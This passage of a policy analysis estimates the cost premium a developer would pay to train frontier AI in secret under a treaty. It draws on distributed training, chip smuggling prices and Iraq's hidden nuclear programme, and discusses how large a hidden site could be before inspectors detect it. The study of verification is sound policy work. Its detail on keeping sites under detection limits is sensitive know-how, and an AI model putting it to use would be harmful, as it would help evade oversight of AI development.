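The premium is defined for runs of equal quality, but Rahman's factor of three compares runs with equal effective computing, so it needs a correction. In the same model, the distributed run is only as good as a centralized run with 64 percent as much computing. At equal quality the ratio is therefore about 4.7 (3 ÷ 0.64). Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh in mild cases, because developers often accept the same inefficiency in training to get a model that is cheaper to run. A range of 3 to 4.7 covers both views.

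Both ends of that range are for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act begins to impose extra duties. The ratio is much higher for larger runs. In Rahman's model, a run with ten times as many operations requires about 120 times as much spending on hardware. If the cost of open training rises only tenfold, the ratio rises from 3 to about 37.

The model also extrapolates a long way, since the largest published run that Rahman cites for this kind of training used about a twentieth of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, and the paper argues for stricter registration of chips. This is a reason to scrutinize the finding that evasion is affordable, which others can do using the published code.

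In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) offer a third estimate, though without figures. They say hiding 100,000 advanced chips under water would bring large cost and schedule penalties, and they think hidden sites on land are more likely.

### What smuggled chips cost

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the resulting black market is the closest AI parallel to Iraq's purchasing network. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Resale prices might be 1.5 to 2 times what the maker charges, though in one case that Epoch AI lists, chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million,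 a markup of 28 percent.

Prices have since changed too fast for any one markup to serve as a standard rate. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold in China for about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in April 2026, 82 percent above the US list price of around $550,000. A few months earlier the same server had cost about 4 million yuan, only 4 percent above the US price at the same exchange rate. A later report, TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, gives a US price of about $400,000, which would make the markup 175 percent.

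Most of the markup is a cost of the embargo, and a developer training openly under the same controls would pay it too. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the rise to a crackdown on smuggling and to strong demand, and the buyers' need for secrecy did not jump twentyfold in a few months. Selling the chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so many buyers have little to hide from their own government. Some do have a reason to be discreet, because they fear US sanctions if the servers appear on their books.

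The 5 to 15 percent commissions on Iraq's purchases through fronts are still the better guide to the share due to secrecy. They matter more in AI than they did in Iraq, where imports may have been about half of all spending. In Rahman's cost model, servers account for about 81 percent of the hardware bill, so a 5 percent commission on servers adds about 4 percent to that bill.

### Why a whole nuclear premium counts costs twice

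Multiplying Rahman's ratio by the premium for Iraq may be misleading. The ratio raises the cost of a model from 100 in the open to 300. The central estimate for Iraq is 18 percent if the duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat served concealment, which would raise the cost further to 354.

That figure counts some costs twice. The Iraqi premium includes a spare plant and the disguise of one conspicuous plant. A developer with many small sites can lose one and carry on, and small sites need little disguise. The factor of three already covers the cost of using many small sites. Without the spare and the disguise, the Iraqi premium falls to about 8 percent and the total to 324, so 30 of the 54 units that the multiplication added were double counting.

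It is also easy to count delay twice. Slow connections make training slower, but Rahman's model adds chips to compensate, so the ratio already includes that loss. The delay worth borrowing from the nuclear figures is the time people lose when they wait for parts or cannot talk to each other.

### How large a hidden site could be

The factor of three assumes that every site is smaller than the strictest reporting limit in any published proposal. If larger sites could stay hidden, the developer would need fewer of them and could avoid much of the expense. The premium therefore depends on how good inspectors are at finding buildings.

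According to Koopmanschap and Barten, sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if the owner doesn't try to hide them. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At a tenth of that scale, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use. If the owner does try to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

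The number of candidate buildings also grows quickly as the limit falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Satellite images are most useful for the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts and notes that smaller ones may sit in existing buildings with no clear signature. It also cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argue that images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside.

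Counting chips gives a different kind of limit, a ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the others could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That ceiling is loose, because it is at least ten times the size of any single site they consider plausible. Some of the missing chips may be the ones smugglers took to China, so adding the two estimates could count those chips twice.

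Even a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be small by current standards. The largest known data center has 15 times that capacity, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A secret developer using the hidden site could break a low limit but could not match the largest non-secret projects.

The limit on size will also loosen as chips improve. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, but computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. With chips three years newer, the same computing capacity would need about 32 megawatts.

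### A worked example

Suppose training a model openly in one data center costs 100, and a developer trains an equally good one at many small hidden sites.

| Running total | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open training in one data center | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With distributed training | 220 | 300 | 470 |
| With middlemen's commissions | 220 | 312 | 527 |
| With security and delay | 220 | 332 | 659 |

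The central case uses Rahman's ratio of 3, and the high case uses the ratio of 4.7 that applies at equal quality. Both treat the whole budget as hardware, because Rahman gives prices only for hardware. The low case uses a guess that hardware makes up 60 percent of the open budget. It assumes that salaries and other expenses stay the same, so the total is 60 × 3 + 40 = 220 percent of the open budget.

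Commissions are zero in the low case, 5 percent of server prices in the central case and 15 percent in the high case. Security and delay together make up 0, 6 or 20 percent of the final total, as in the Iraqi estimate. The example includes no spare site and no separate disguise, for the reasons given above. It also omits Iraq's savings from secrecy, because they have no obvious counterpart here.

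The premium is therefore about 230 percent, with a range of 120 to 560 percent. In the central case, only 32 of the 232 units of extra cost come from nuclear history, so better evidence on distributed training would improve the estimate far more than better evidence on Iraq.

The total is much lower if one large hidden site is enough. No AI study has estimated the cost of disguising such a site on land, so an analyst can apply the full Iraqi premium without double-counting. Iraq's likely range of 2–54 percent gives a total of 102–154. This may be somewhat too low, because chips are a larger share of the budget than imports were in Iraq. Even so, the gap between about 130 and about 330 suggests how much inspectors could add to a violator's costs if they could reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

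A government might instead want to know the whole cost of breaking a treaty, including the black-market price of chips. If servers cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, the central total rises to roughly 450–580. Most of this increase comes from the embargo rather than from hiding the program.

### Turning extra cost into delay

AI training gets cheaper every year, so a developer that cannot afford the premium can wait. Suppose open training costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. If hiding multiplies the cost by *r*, then after *t* years hidden training costs *rC* ÷ *g<sup>t</sup>*. It becomes as cheap as open training is today when *g<sup>t</sup>* equals *r*, which gives:

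Delay in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, with *r* = 3, the delay is 1.10 ÷ 2.56 = 0.43 years, or about five months. But the rate doesn't measure the cost of training a model, which is the question here. It also varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year for one mathematics test and 24.5-fold for another.

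Training an AI to a fixed level of capability gets cheaper for two reasons. First, it takes less computing each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Second, a dollar buys more computing, by an estimated factor of 1.49 a year in Epoch AI's trend data. Together they make training about 15 times cheaper each year, and the delay is again about five months. The close match with the benchmark figure is a coincidence.

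| Basis for the yearly fall in cost | *g* | Delay if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a benchmark score | 13 | 5 months |
| Training cost, Epoch AI's best guess | 15 | 5 months |
| Training cost, Epoch AI's range | 3–75 | 12 to 3 months |
| Training cost, Rahman's current rates | 4.1 | 9 months |
| Training cost, Rahman's rates under a strict treaty | 1.6 | 28 months |

Some estimates put the rate of progress higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least computing that any model has needed to reach a given level, a measure that closely fits the situation of a hidden developer trying to catch up. A 60-fold yearly rate, combined with cheaper chips, would cut the delay to three months. However, Epoch AI notes that some improvements in training help large runs more than small ones. A developer limited to small runs would benefit less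 and wait longer.

The last row of the table matters most for a treaty, because all the other rates come from a world in which thousands of researchers openly improve AI. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty hardware would improve by 6 percent a year and software by 50 percent. At those rates, the same threefold cost would cause a delay of more than two years, whereas doubling the cost ratio from 3 to 6 at today's rates would add only about three months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative.

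The conversion expresses the extra cost of secrecy as an equivalent delay, so the two should not be added. A developer can pay three times as much to train in secret now, or wait five months and do it for what open training costs today. The formula assumes the cost of hiding falls as fast as the cost of training. If inspectors improve in the meantime, *r* rises and the wait is longer.

### Whether the nuclear comparison is useful

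Supporters of the comparison use it mainly for inspection methods. Baker and colleagues cite arms control as evidence that rival states can cooperate against an extreme shared danger, and describe whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as tools with precedents. The Federation of American Scientists begins its guide to data centers with how analysts study images of a nuclear reactor, looking for buildings, fences, roads and signs of construction. One obvious similarity between a large data center and Tarmiya is the power supply, since the plant's 175-megawatt substation could have supplied about 100,000 H100s.

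Scher also borrows from nuclear practice, including the inspectors who work full time at US power plants. But he thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons projects, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them. According to work he cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Iraq's costs can't tell us how much it would cost to hide experiments that small.

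The comparison is also weak on technology, because centrifuges are both cheap and easy to hide, whereas distributed training is easier to hide than a large data center but costs more. The example therefore takes its technology cost from AI research and uses Iraq only for purchasing, security and delay, which depend more on people than on physics.

Even those borrowed items would be wrong under some conditions. A developer facing inspectors with power to enter any building might have to spend far more than Iraq did. Unlike Iraq, a private company could not jail an employee who talked. If AI systems did most of the research, a developer would have fewer people to vet, and the Iraqi figure for security staff would be too high. A developer that stole a finished model could copy and run it without paying for training, whereas Pakistan still had to build a plant from its stolen centrifuge design.
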